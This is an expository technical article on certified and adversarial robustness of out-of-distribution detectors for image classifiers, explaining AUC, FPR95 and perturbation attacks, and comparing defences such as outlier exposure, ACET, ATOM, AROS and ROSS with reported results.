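# Certified lower bounds on the AUC of out-of-distribution detectors

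## Out-of-distribution detection and the area under the ROC curve

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that decides whether an input belongs to the task a machine-learning model learned. The usual setting is image classification. A network trained to distinguish ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still give a photograph of a chair one of those ten labels, and the detector is meant to flag the photograph before anyone relies on the label. Inputs of the kind the classifier learned from are called in-distribution (ID), and those that belong to none of its classes are called OOD.

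Researchers usually evaluate a detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well its scores separate ID from OOD inputs. An AUC measured on ordinary test images applies only to those images, and slightly altering an OOD image can often make the detector accept it as ID. A certified lower bound, or guaranteed AUC, is a value that the AUC on a given test set provably cannot fall below under any small changes to the OOD images.

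### Logits, confidence and the rejection rule

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \exp f_2(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}$$

The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With three classes and logits 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the confidence is 0.936. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The confidence is at least $1/K$, or 10% for ten classes, and it equals $1/K$ when all logits are equal.

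The formula's probabilities sum to one on any input, which leaves no probability for "none of the above". Ordinary training rewards high confidence in the right class on ID images but does not constrain the output on anything else, such as an image of a chair. The architecture can make overconfidence worse. Most networks in this field use the ReLU activation, $\max\{0, z\}$, which makes the logits piecewise linear in the input. Far enough out along a straight line, the logits are linear, the gap between the largest and the rest typically keeps growing, and the confidence climbs towards 100%. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) cites a 2019 proof of this behaviour. Pixel values have a limited range, so a result about inputs very far from the data implies little about real images, but networks can be overconfident on those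 too. In the same paper, a normally trained digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91.5% on handwritten letters.

Confidence still tends to be higher on ID inputs, so it can serve as a detection score, a number $S(x)$ that is higher when the input $x$ looks in-distribution. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) give the standard decision rule, which accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ for a fixed threshold $\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Many other scores exist, including some that combine all the logits and others that measure how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training images. Most work on certified detection uses plain confidence.

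### The ROC curve, FPR95 and the AUC

At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from above the highest score to below the lowest.

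FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. It corresponds to a single point on the ROC curve, and lower values are better. The AUC is the area under the whole curve, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

Suppose four ID inputs have scores 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs have scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. As the threshold falls from 1, it first passes three ID scores, and the curve rises vertically to 0.75. It then passes the OOD score 0.70, and the curve moves right by 0.25. At the ID score 0.60 the curve rises to 1, and the last three OOD scores move it right to the point (1, 1). The area under the curve is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9375.

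Counting pairs gives the same AUC. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input, and the ID input has the higher score in 15 of them. In the remaining pair, the ID input scores 0.60 and the OOD input scores 0.70. The AUC is therefore 15/16 = 0.9375.

This is no accident of the numbers. With $m$ ID inputs and $n$ OOD inputs, and no equal scores, the curve moves right by $1/n$ each time the threshold passes an OOD score. Its height at that moment is the share of ID scores lying above that OOD score. The strip of area underneath is therefore the number of ID inputs that beat this OOD input, divided by $mn$. Adding up the strips gives

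$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\#\{(\text{ID}, \text{OOD}) \text{ pairs in which the ID input scores higher}\}}{m\,n}$$

which is also the chance that a randomly drawn ID test input outscores a randomly drawn OOD one. Perfect separation gives 100%, and an AUC of 0% means that every OOD input outscores every ID input.

The AUC therefore depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier with 91.5% mean confidence on letters had an AUC of 88.0% against those same letters, because its confidence on digits was mostly higher still. A classifier can thus have a respectable AUC even when its confidences are unreliable. It is also possible for one detector to have the better AUC and another the better FPR95. In the example above, FPR95 is 25%. With only four ID inputs, accepting 95% of them means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.60 and the OOD input at 0.70 is accepted too.

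Some papers reverse the roles of the classes, which changes the meaning of FPR95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Its AUC is unaffected, since the pairs are the same. Published FPR95 figures are also subject to sampling error. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed threshold, the standard error of a measured FPR95 is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ with $n$ OOD images. This bound is just under 2 percentage points for 655 images and 2.9 points for 300, the size of one OOD test set in the certified literature.

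### What to do with ties

Two inputs can get the same score, most often because a computer rounds two very high confidences to exactly 1. The usual convention, built into standard software, counts a tied pair as half a correctly ordered pair. This treats the two classes symmetrically, but it gives an AUC of 50% to a classifier that outputs the same confidence for every input and so cannot separate the classes at all.

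Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also define a "conservative AUC", which counts only the pairs in which the ID input scores strictly higher. The constant classifier has a conservative AUC of 0. If the top OOD score in the worked example were 0.60 instead of 0.70, the usual AUC would be 15.5/16, about 0.969, and the conservative AUC would stay at 15/16.

The stricter rule matters more for guarantees than for ordinary measurement. Suppose a classifier has exactly 100% confidence on most ID inputs, and the only provable upper bound on its confidence for each OOD input is also 100%. Half credit for ties would then give a guaranteed AUC of nearly 50%, even though the bounds are trivial. The two conventions agree on every figure that Bitterwolf and colleagues report, because their models' confidences differ enough to avoid ties.

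### The datasets

Certified detection has mostly stayed with small images. These datasets recur:

- MNIST: 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- EMNIST: handwritten characters in the same style. Its 20,800 test letters serve as OOD inputs for digit classifiers.
- SVHN: 32×32 colour photographs of house-number digits, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing.
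- CIFAR-10: 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and size with 100 classes. None of them is a CIFAR-10 class, though "pickup truck" comes close to CIFAR-10's trucks.
- Restricted ImageNet: larger photographs from part of the ImageNet collection, in nine broad animal categories.

In a typical experiment, one dataset supplies the ID inputs and several others supply the OOD inputs. Some pairs of datasets are much harder to separate than others. House numbers look nothing like animals, but a handwritten "l" may be indistinguishable from a 1, so an AUC of 100% is unrealistic for digits against letters.

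### Outlier exposure

If ordinary training places no demand on OOD inputs, the obvious remedy is to add one. Hendrycks and colleagues did this under the name outlier exposure. Alongside $N$ labelled ID images $x_i$ with classes $y_i$, training uses $M$ unlabelled images $z_j$ from elsewhere, the training outliers, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z_j)\right)$$

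The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The bracketed term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output. It is smallest when all $K$ classes get equal probability, which for ten classes gives log 10, or about 2.30. If the classifier assigns an outlier to one class with 99% confidence and spreads the remainder evenly, the cross-entropy is about 6.12. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much this term counts against accuracy on the ID task. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, which they chose so that accuracy barely changed.

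Their outliers for the small-image tasks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web-scraped collection, with the CIFAR images removed. On OOD test datasets absent from training, the average AUC of confidence rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. Those scores are now dated, but the findings about which outliers help have lasted. The outliers need not closely resemble the eventual OOD inputs, but they do need to be varied. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at rejecting emojis. Exposure to images distorted with noise did not improve detection of new OOD inputs, because the network memorised the statistical pattern of the noise.

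### How well detection works on unaltered images

Benchmarks now group OOD data by how similar it is to the ID classes. Far-OOD images have clearly different content from the ID classes, such as textures shown to a classifier of everyday objects. Near-OOD images show things closely related to the ID classes, such as a species the classifier has no label for.

Clean detection is close to solved on far-OOD data and on most of the small datasets. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a large pretrained vision network, unchanged, and scores each image by the distance between its features and those of unlabelled ID images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this reached an AUC of 98.3% against SVHN and 97.0% against CIFAR-100. With 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data, the AUC was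 lower on two near-OOD sets, at 90.8% on NINCO and 86.5% on SSB-hard.

Rozumnyi and colleagues find the same slope with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the ID data. They ran 21 detectors on one strong classifier and recorded the best result for each OOD dataset:

| OOD images | Best AUC | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| NINCO (near) | 96.7% | 16.9% |
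| SSB-hard (near) | 92.7% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% |

The last row is their own benchmark, 655 mislabeled pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. More than half show a close sibling of the labeled class. Even with an AUC of 96.7% on NINCO, the detector accepts about one OOD image in six.

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because someone deploying a detector can't choose the best one after seeing the OOD data. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 17 scores across five combinations of network and ID dataset. The best score averaged an AUC of 84.9%, while plain confidence averaged 79.2%, with an FPR95 of 71.0%. One method had an AUC of 80.8% on a small CIFAR-100 network but 36.8%, worse than guessing, on an ImageNet transformer. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same architecture and also found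 no universally best method. In their tests, detection declined slightly once classification accuracy exceeded that of the standard training recipe, so more accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detection. Confidence is therefore a fairly weak score by current standards when the network is trained without outliers.

For a detector or model trained with OOD examples, the most informative AUC is the one measured on OOD datasets left out of training. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted a linear score to a network's features using half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. They then repeated the fit using only other OOD datasets. The AUC dropped from 98.91% to 91.65% on ImageNet and from 94.51% to 74.70% on CIFAR-100, where a reference score with no fitting reached 80.84%. Most of the apparent gain from fitting came from recognising the particular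 dataset.

### Perturbation balls

All of these figures come from unmodified images, and they can fail to hold when the images are changed by amounts too small to notice. To measure the size of a change, we can treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel and colour channel. For MNIST, $d$ = 784, and for CIFAR, $d$ = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A perturbation ball is the set of all valid images within a distance $\varepsilon$ (the radius) of a given image $x$. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance.

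The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single number. The ℓ∞ ball around $x$ is

$$\{z \in [0,1]^d : |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

so every value in the image may shift by up to $\varepsilon$, all at once and independently. Bitterwolf and colleagues use radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 these come to about 76, 8 and 2.5 brightness levels. The CIFAR-10 change is hardly visible. The MNIST change is not subtle at all, as it can turn black into a dark grey everywhere.

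The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius in this norm limits the combined change across all values. For a CIFAR image, a radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range if the rest stay fixed, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.009 each.

An ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains this ℓ∞ ball has radius $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.55 for a CIFAR image at $\varepsilon$ = 0.01. A guarantee in one norm therefore implies a guarantee in the other, but at a radius that may be about 55 times smaller.

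## Worst-case AUC and what adversarial perturbations do to detectors

The worst-case AUC is the AUC that remains when every OOD input moves to the highest-scoring point of its perturbation ball. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, define it as the probability that a random ID input $x$ outscores everything in the ball around a random OOD input $z$:

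$$\mathrm{WCAUC} = \Pr_{x,\,z}\left[\,S(x) > \max_{z' \in B_\varepsilon(z)} S(z')\right]$$

Here $B_\varepsilon(z)$ is the perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $z$. On a test set, the probability is a fraction of ID–OOD pairs, as for the clean AUC.

In the earlier example, the ID scores are 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and the OOD scores are 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If the highest scores in the balls around the four OOD inputs are 0.97, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.30, the first is below only one ID score, the second is below two, and the other two are still below all four. Only 11 of the 16 pairs are then correctly ordered, so the AUC drops from 93.75% to 68.75%.

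Raising an OOD input's score can only lower the AUC or leave it unchanged. The attacker's best perturbation of each OOD input is therefore the one that maximises its score, whichever ID inputs it is compared with, so each OOD input can be treated separately. Meinke and colleagues considered a stricter definition based on only the worst OOD input, but a single OOD image with high confidence would bring that value close to zero.

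An AUC of 50% corresponds to guessing, and few detectors do much worse on clean images. An attacker who alters the OOD images can push the AUC well below 50%, which means that the detector usually scores an altered OOD image as more in-distribution than a real ID image.

### Which inputs the attacker may change

An attacker could also work from the other side and lower the scores of ID inputs until the detector rejects them. Allowing both moves gives a stricter quantity:

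$$\Pr_{x,\,z}\left[\,\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} S(x') > \max_{z' \in B_\varepsilon(z)} S(z')\right]$$

If the four ID scores in the example could fall to 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35, only 8 of the 16 pairs would stay correctly ordered.

*Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), counts both directions as part of robust OOD detection and separates them from the more familiar adversarial attack, in which a slightly altered ID image receives the wrong class label. An attack on the label is a poor test of a detector. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tried both kinds of attack on a defence called OSAD. Attacking the label cut classification accuracy to 41.9% but left a detection AUC of 81.3%. Attacking the detection score left an accuracy of 77.7% and an AUC of 54.4%.

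Meinke and colleagues give two reasons for letting the attacker change only the OOD inputs. First, small changes don't affect OOD and in-distribution (ID) images in the same way. A chair is far from every animal class, so no imperceptible change should bring it into one. A slightly altered photograph of a dog may still count as ID if the change resembles camera noise, but other changes of the same size may make the image so unlike the training data that rejecting it is arguably correct. Second, making a classifier robust around ID images is known to reduce its ordinary accuracy, which discourages people from using such methods.

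Azizmalayeri and colleagues disagree with the first reason. A small perturbation leaves the content of an image unchanged, so in their view a detector should still accept the dog. They attack both ID and OOD inputs, and note that this is much harder to withstand because the attacker effectively has twice the budget. In a two-dimensional toy experiment, they also found that the two defenses can conflict, because training against altered OOD points tightened the boundary around the ID data and left less room for altered ID points.

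Which number is more useful depends on what happens after a rejection. If a rejected image goes to a human reviewer, an attack on ID inputs wastes the reviewer's time, while an attack on OOD inputs lets a meaningless label through unnoticed. If a rejection stops a vehicle or delays a diagnosis, both errors are serious. The standard worst-case AUC and the certified bounds built on it cover only the OOD half of the second formula, so they don't measure how well a detector withstands an attacker who wants valid inputs rejected.

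### How attacks estimate the worst case

Nobody can compute the worst-case AUC of a large network exactly, because the score is a complicated function of thousands of pixel values. An attack searches the ball for a high-scoring point. The point it finds can't score higher than the true maximum, so the adversarial AUC is at least as high as the worst-case AUC. A proven upper bound on the score gives a lower bound on the worst-case AUC, called the guaranteed AUC. If an attack in the example reached scores of only 0.90, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.25, the adversarial AUC would be 13/16, or 81.25%, while the worst-case AUC is 68.75%.

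The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs rather than descends. Starting from a point $z_0$ in the ball, it repeats

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla S(z_t)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla S$ shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel value to raise the score. For an ℓ∞ ball, the attack moves every value by the same step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has left the ball or the valid range from 0 to 1. After a few hundred steps, the attack returns the highest-scoring image it found.

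PGD can get stuck on a small local peak, so careful evaluations add several things:

- Restarts run the attack again from other points in the ball.
- Transfer attacks take images that fooled one model and try them on another, either directly or as new starting points.
- Query-based attacks need only the scores and no gradients. Square Attack, for example, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the score.

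Meinke and colleagues used a 500-step version of PGD with automatic step sizes and five restarts, another version of PGD with 200 steps and seven starting points, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. For each image, they kept the highest score that any attack found. Because this takes a lot of compute, they attacked only 1,000 images from most OOD datasets and fewer when the images were larger.

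### Zero gradients on OOD inputs

Gradient attacks are particularly weak on OOD inputs because training a detector for low confidence on outliers encourages its output to be nearly constant around them. In a ReLU network, the output can be exactly constant. If every neuron in some layer receives a negative input, the layer outputs zero, so small changes to the image don't affect the logits and the gradient is zero.

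A score that depends on one pixel value, $z$, shows the problem. Let $S(z) = 0.1 + 10\max\{0,\, z - 0.5\}$ and start PGD at $z = 0.45$ with a radius of 0.1. The gradient there is zero, so PGD never moves and returns a confidence of 10%, although the confidence reaches 60% at $z = 0.55$, the edge of the ball. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, the detector looks perfectly robust to PGD.

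Flat regions are a smaller problem around ID images, since a classifier that predicts well can hardly be constant across whole neighbourhoods of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues encountered flat regions on MNIST with models they had trained to be unconfident across entire balls. At a radius of 0.3, a random starting point often landed in a completely flat region, so they moved the random starts to within 0.01 of the original image. They also added an attack that starts from the highest-contrast image the ball allows, where a gradient was more likely. That attack backtracked and halved its step whenever a move failed to raise the confidence, to avoid stepping back into a flat region.

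Bitterwolf and colleagues then tested each model on the best images found against all the others. Without those transfer attacks, a detector called CEDA would have seemed much more robust than it was. Outlier exposure did not show the same effect, though its training differs from CEDA's only in the form of the penalty for confident outliers. Even so, they warned that some of their adversarial AUCs might still be too high.

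### The damage to ordinary detectors

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, adversarial perturbations reduced outlier exposure's AUC against CIFAR-100 from 92.4% to 11.0%. The altered CIFAR-100 images scored higher than unaltered CIFAR-10 images in 89% of pairs. Against SVHN, the AUC fell from 97.6% to 3.7%. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers fell from 84.3% to 13.0% on CIFAR-100, so outlier exposure's advantage on clean images disappeared under attack.

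Outlier exposure kept more of its advantage on simpler data. For house numbers against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.03, it still had an AUC of 60.2%, compared with 11.3% for ordinary training. For digits against letters at a radius of 0.3, its AUC was 50.9%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary training.

More accurate classifiers offered no protection. Meinke and colleagues used outlier exposure to train a CIFAR-10 network with 94.9% classification accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the one that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested. Its AUC against CIFAR-100 fell from 91.1% to below 1%, and its FPR95 rose from 52.2% to 99.9%, so nearly every altered image passed the usual threshold. On the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, again at a radius of 0.01, the AUC of outlier exposure fell from 99.7% to 0.4% against photographs of aircraft and from 96.9% to 0.2% against flowers.

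### ACET and ATOM

The natural defence is to train on the altered outliers. Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training (ACET), which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf introduced in 2019, replaces the outlier term of the training loss with its worst value in the ball:

$$\frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\; \max_{\hat z \in B_\varepsilon(z_j)} L_{\mathrm{out}}(\hat z)$$

$L_{\mathrm{out}}$ penalizes confidence on an outlier. The original version used smoothed noise as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues got much better results with outliers from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. They used the cross-entropy penalty from outlier exposure and approximated the maximum with a 40-step PGD attack. Their CIFAR-10 model had an AUC of 74.5% against attacked CIFAR-100 images (90.7% clean) and 88.0% against attacked SVHN images (96.6% clean).

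An attack estimates the maximum inside this loss, so training can reduce the loss either by lowering the true maximum or by shaping the network so that the attack fails to find it. We can't tell which has happened from the loss alone.

ATOM, which Jiefeng Chen and colleagues published in 2021, combines adversarial training on outliers with outlier mining, a procedure that picks out the most informative outliers for training. By the account of Meinke and colleagues, the ATOM paper reported nearly perfect adversarial AUCs at a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). Meinke and colleagues then attacked the models that ATOM's authors had released, both ATOM and ACET, at the much easier radius of 0.01:

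| Released model and its ID data | AUC against the other CIFAR dataset, clean → attacked | SVHN | LSUN classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 14.4% | 99.6% → 8.6% | 99.7% → 40.0% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% → 80.5% | 95.3% → 87.6% | 98.9% → 95.0% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 64.3% → 0.2% | 93.6% → 0.2% | 97.5% → 9.3% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% → 0.2% | 90.2% → 0.0% | 96.0% → 2.1% |

Three of the four models had almost no robustness. The CIFAR-10 ACET model performed well under attack, so adversarial training on outliers can work, at least against the attacks tried so far.

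However, neither ACET nor ATOM works reliably. Meinke and colleagues also retrained both methods with a different network architecture and a different outlier collection. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, ACET's adversarial AUC was only 4.0%, while ATOM's was 21.7%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the retrained ATOM was the stronger method, with an adversarial AUC of 50.3% against CIFAR-10 and 67.0% against SVHN, but its classification accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 77.3% for outlier exposure. Robustness also failed to carry over between OOD datasets. The retrained CIFAR-10 version of ATOM was perfectly robust to altered noise images, but its adversarial AUC was only 22.3% on held-out images from its own outlier collection. An adversarial AUC therefore describes one trained model on one OOD dataset and is a poor guide to the training method in general.

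### Attacks on both sides

The defences above protect only against attacks on OOD inputs. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks (2020)* reported that existing detectors "can fail catastrophically" under attacks on either ID or OOD inputs, and so introduced ALOE, which trains on altered ID images as well as altered outliers.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE and many other detectors at 8/255, a common radius in research on adversarial attacks but much larger than the one ALOE's authors had used, 1/255. They averaged the AUC over eight OOD datasets, from handwritten digits to birds and flowers. Some of their results with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

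| Detector | Clean | ID inputs attacked | OOD inputs attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, feature distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, confidence | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The detector with the best clean AUC fell to an AUC of zero when both ID and OOD images were attacked, and nearly all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing. The two transformer detectors in the table use the same network with different scores. Confidence is more vulnerable to attacks on OOD images, which raise it, while the distance-based score is more vulnerable to attacks on ID images.

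Their own method, ATD, takes features from a network already trained to resist attacks and trains a second network to separate ID features from OOD features. Some of the OOD features come from real food photographs, and a generator produces the others to resemble ID data. During training, ATD attacks the real ID and OOD images but not the generated features.

The attacks used 10 steps of PGD on most baselines and 100 on ATD and ATOM, each from a single starting point. More steps could only have lowered the baselines' scores, so the finding that they fail is safe. The higher scores are less certain. For ATOM with CIFAR-100 as ID data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUC of 72.8% with only the OOD inputs attacked. Meinke and colleagues attacked the released CIFAR-100 ATOM model at a third of that radius, and its AUC was at most 15% on each of the four datasets they used. The OOD datasets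 differ, and the trained models may too, but a single PGD run probably missed most of the possible drop in AUC.

### AROS

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, proposed AROS, a detector designed to make perturbations shrink inside the network. It uses the features of a classifier trained on adversarially perturbed ID images. It needs no extra outlier images, because it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples artificial OOD features from the low-probability regions of these distributions.

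Each feature vector then becomes the starting state $z(0)$ of a differential equation $dz/dt = h(z)$ with a learned $h$. An equilibrium is a state where $h(z) = 0$, and it is stable in Lyapunov's sense if states that start close to it stay close. The training loss pushes the features towards stable equilibria, so that a slightly disturbed feature vector should drift back. It does this by pushing each diagonal entry of the matrix of derivatives of $h$ to be negative and larger in magnitude than the combined magnitudes of the other entries in its row. Every eigenvalue then has a negative real part, and small disturbances die out. A last layer with orthogonal weights keeps the ID and OOD equilibria apart and outputs the probability that the input is OOD.

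Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both ID and OOD images at 8/255 with 1,000 steps of PGD and ten random starts. They also used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and an adaptive version of it. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 they report these AUCs:

| Detector | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% |
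| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |

RODEO, another adversarially trained detector, relies on a large pretrained model. ATD's score is far below the 69.3% originally reported for it. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute such gaps to stronger attacks and harder data, since ATD's original average included easy datasets such as MNIST. The older detectors were also fragile without an attacker. Adding Gaussian noise to both sets of images reduced ATOM's AUC from 94.2% to 57.3%, but AROS's only from 88.2% to 84.3%.

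AROS also outperforms the other detectors on larger images. With ImageNet as the ID data and textures as the OOD data, its AUC was 78.3% on clean images and 69.2% under perturbations of radius 4/255. The best of the other detectors had an AUC of 21.8% under the same perturbations.

Nearly all of this robustness depends on the stability loss. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy, the AUC under PGD fell from 80.1% to 17.6%, while the clean AUC fell only from 88.2% to 81.4%. The equilibria may be working as intended, but a system that shrinks differences between nearby features may also shrink the gradients that an attack follows. Mirzaei and Mathis acknowledge that layers of this kind are prone to vanishing gradients, and present the orthogonal layer partly as a remedy. The small further drop under AutoAttack, which normally includes a query-based attack, is some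 evidence against gradient masking.

The stability theorem applies only to states that start close enough to an equilibrium, and it doesn't specify how close. The loss encourages the theorem's conditions but doesn't enforce them, and the theorem doesn't cover the network that turns pixels into features. AROS therefore has no guaranteed radius in pixel values within which its score is safe, and the evidence for its robustness is still that particular attacks failed.

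*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a method that smooths sharp regions of the training loss. The goal is to learn features that change less under attack.

### ROSS

All of these defences require training a new model. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a score called ROSS that works with an existing classifier. It makes 25 copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and computes an ordinary detection score on every copy. From the 25 scores it takes the median $m$ and the median absolute deviation $s$, which is the median distance of the scores from $m$. The final score is

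$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}} = \min(m, c) + \max(0,\, m - c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.05. The cutoff $c$ is the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed with their medians.

Suppose $c$ = 0.6. An input with a median of 0.5 keeps that score whatever its deviation. An input with a median of 0.9 gets 0.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.4 if its deviation is 0.01, but 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.05 if its deviation is 0.1. The formula rewards stability only in inputs that already look in-distribution. The idea is that scores fluctuate more around OOD inputs, where training has not shaped the network. On one graphics card, the extra copies raised the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

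Stoica and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD in each direction separately, lowering the scores of ID images or raising those of OOD images. These are some of their AUCs at 4/255, averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Score | CIFAR-10, ID attacked | CIFAR-10, OOD attacked | CIFAR-100, ID attacked | CIFAR-100, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 48.7% | 25.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
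| fDBD | 58.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 28.4% |
| ROSS with confidence | 69.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% | 52.8% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 58.5% |

The fDBD score estimates how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundaries. ODIN and PRO both perturb the input before scoring it, ODIN with a small change that raises the confidence and PRO with several steps that lower the score. Stoica and colleagues argue that each method therefore resists one attack and is exposed to the other.

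Their figures support this fairly well for PRO. On CIFAR-10, it added 13.5 points to fDBD when the ID images were attacked and 4.1 points when the OOD images were. On CIFAR-100, it added 5.9 points under attacks on ID images but lost 2.0 under attacks on OOD images. The evidence on ODIN is mixed. On CIFAR-100, it did better than plain confidence against attacks on OOD images and worse against attacks on ID images, as the argument predicts. On CIFAR-10, it barely differed from confidence under either attack.

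ROSS is almost equally robust in both directions, but at 8/255 the version with fDBD scored about 59% on CIFAR-10 and only 43% to 45% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. The noise also lowers clean performance. With GEN, an entropy-based score, a noise level of 0.025 gave a clean average of 91.2% on CIFAR-10 but 18.9% under the strongest attack on OOD images. At the chosen level of 0.1, the two figures were 84.7% and 54.3%.

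The stability bonus seems to matter less than the median. On clean CIFAR-100 data, the deviation by itself had an AUC of 34.4%, so the scores of OOD images were usually *more* stable than those of ID images, the reverse of what the method assumes. ROSS and the plain median were practically tied there, at 69.8% and 69.9%, and also on ImageNet. (The plain median has the further advantage that it can come with a certificate.)

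A larger doubt is that the main tables use images that PGD optimised against the underlying score, such as confidence, rather than against ROSS itself. This is close to the mistake that Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticised in earlier work, where the attack and the detector had different targets. The noise in ROSS is more than three times the largest permitted change to a pixel, and it may remove the effect of a perturbation designed without it.

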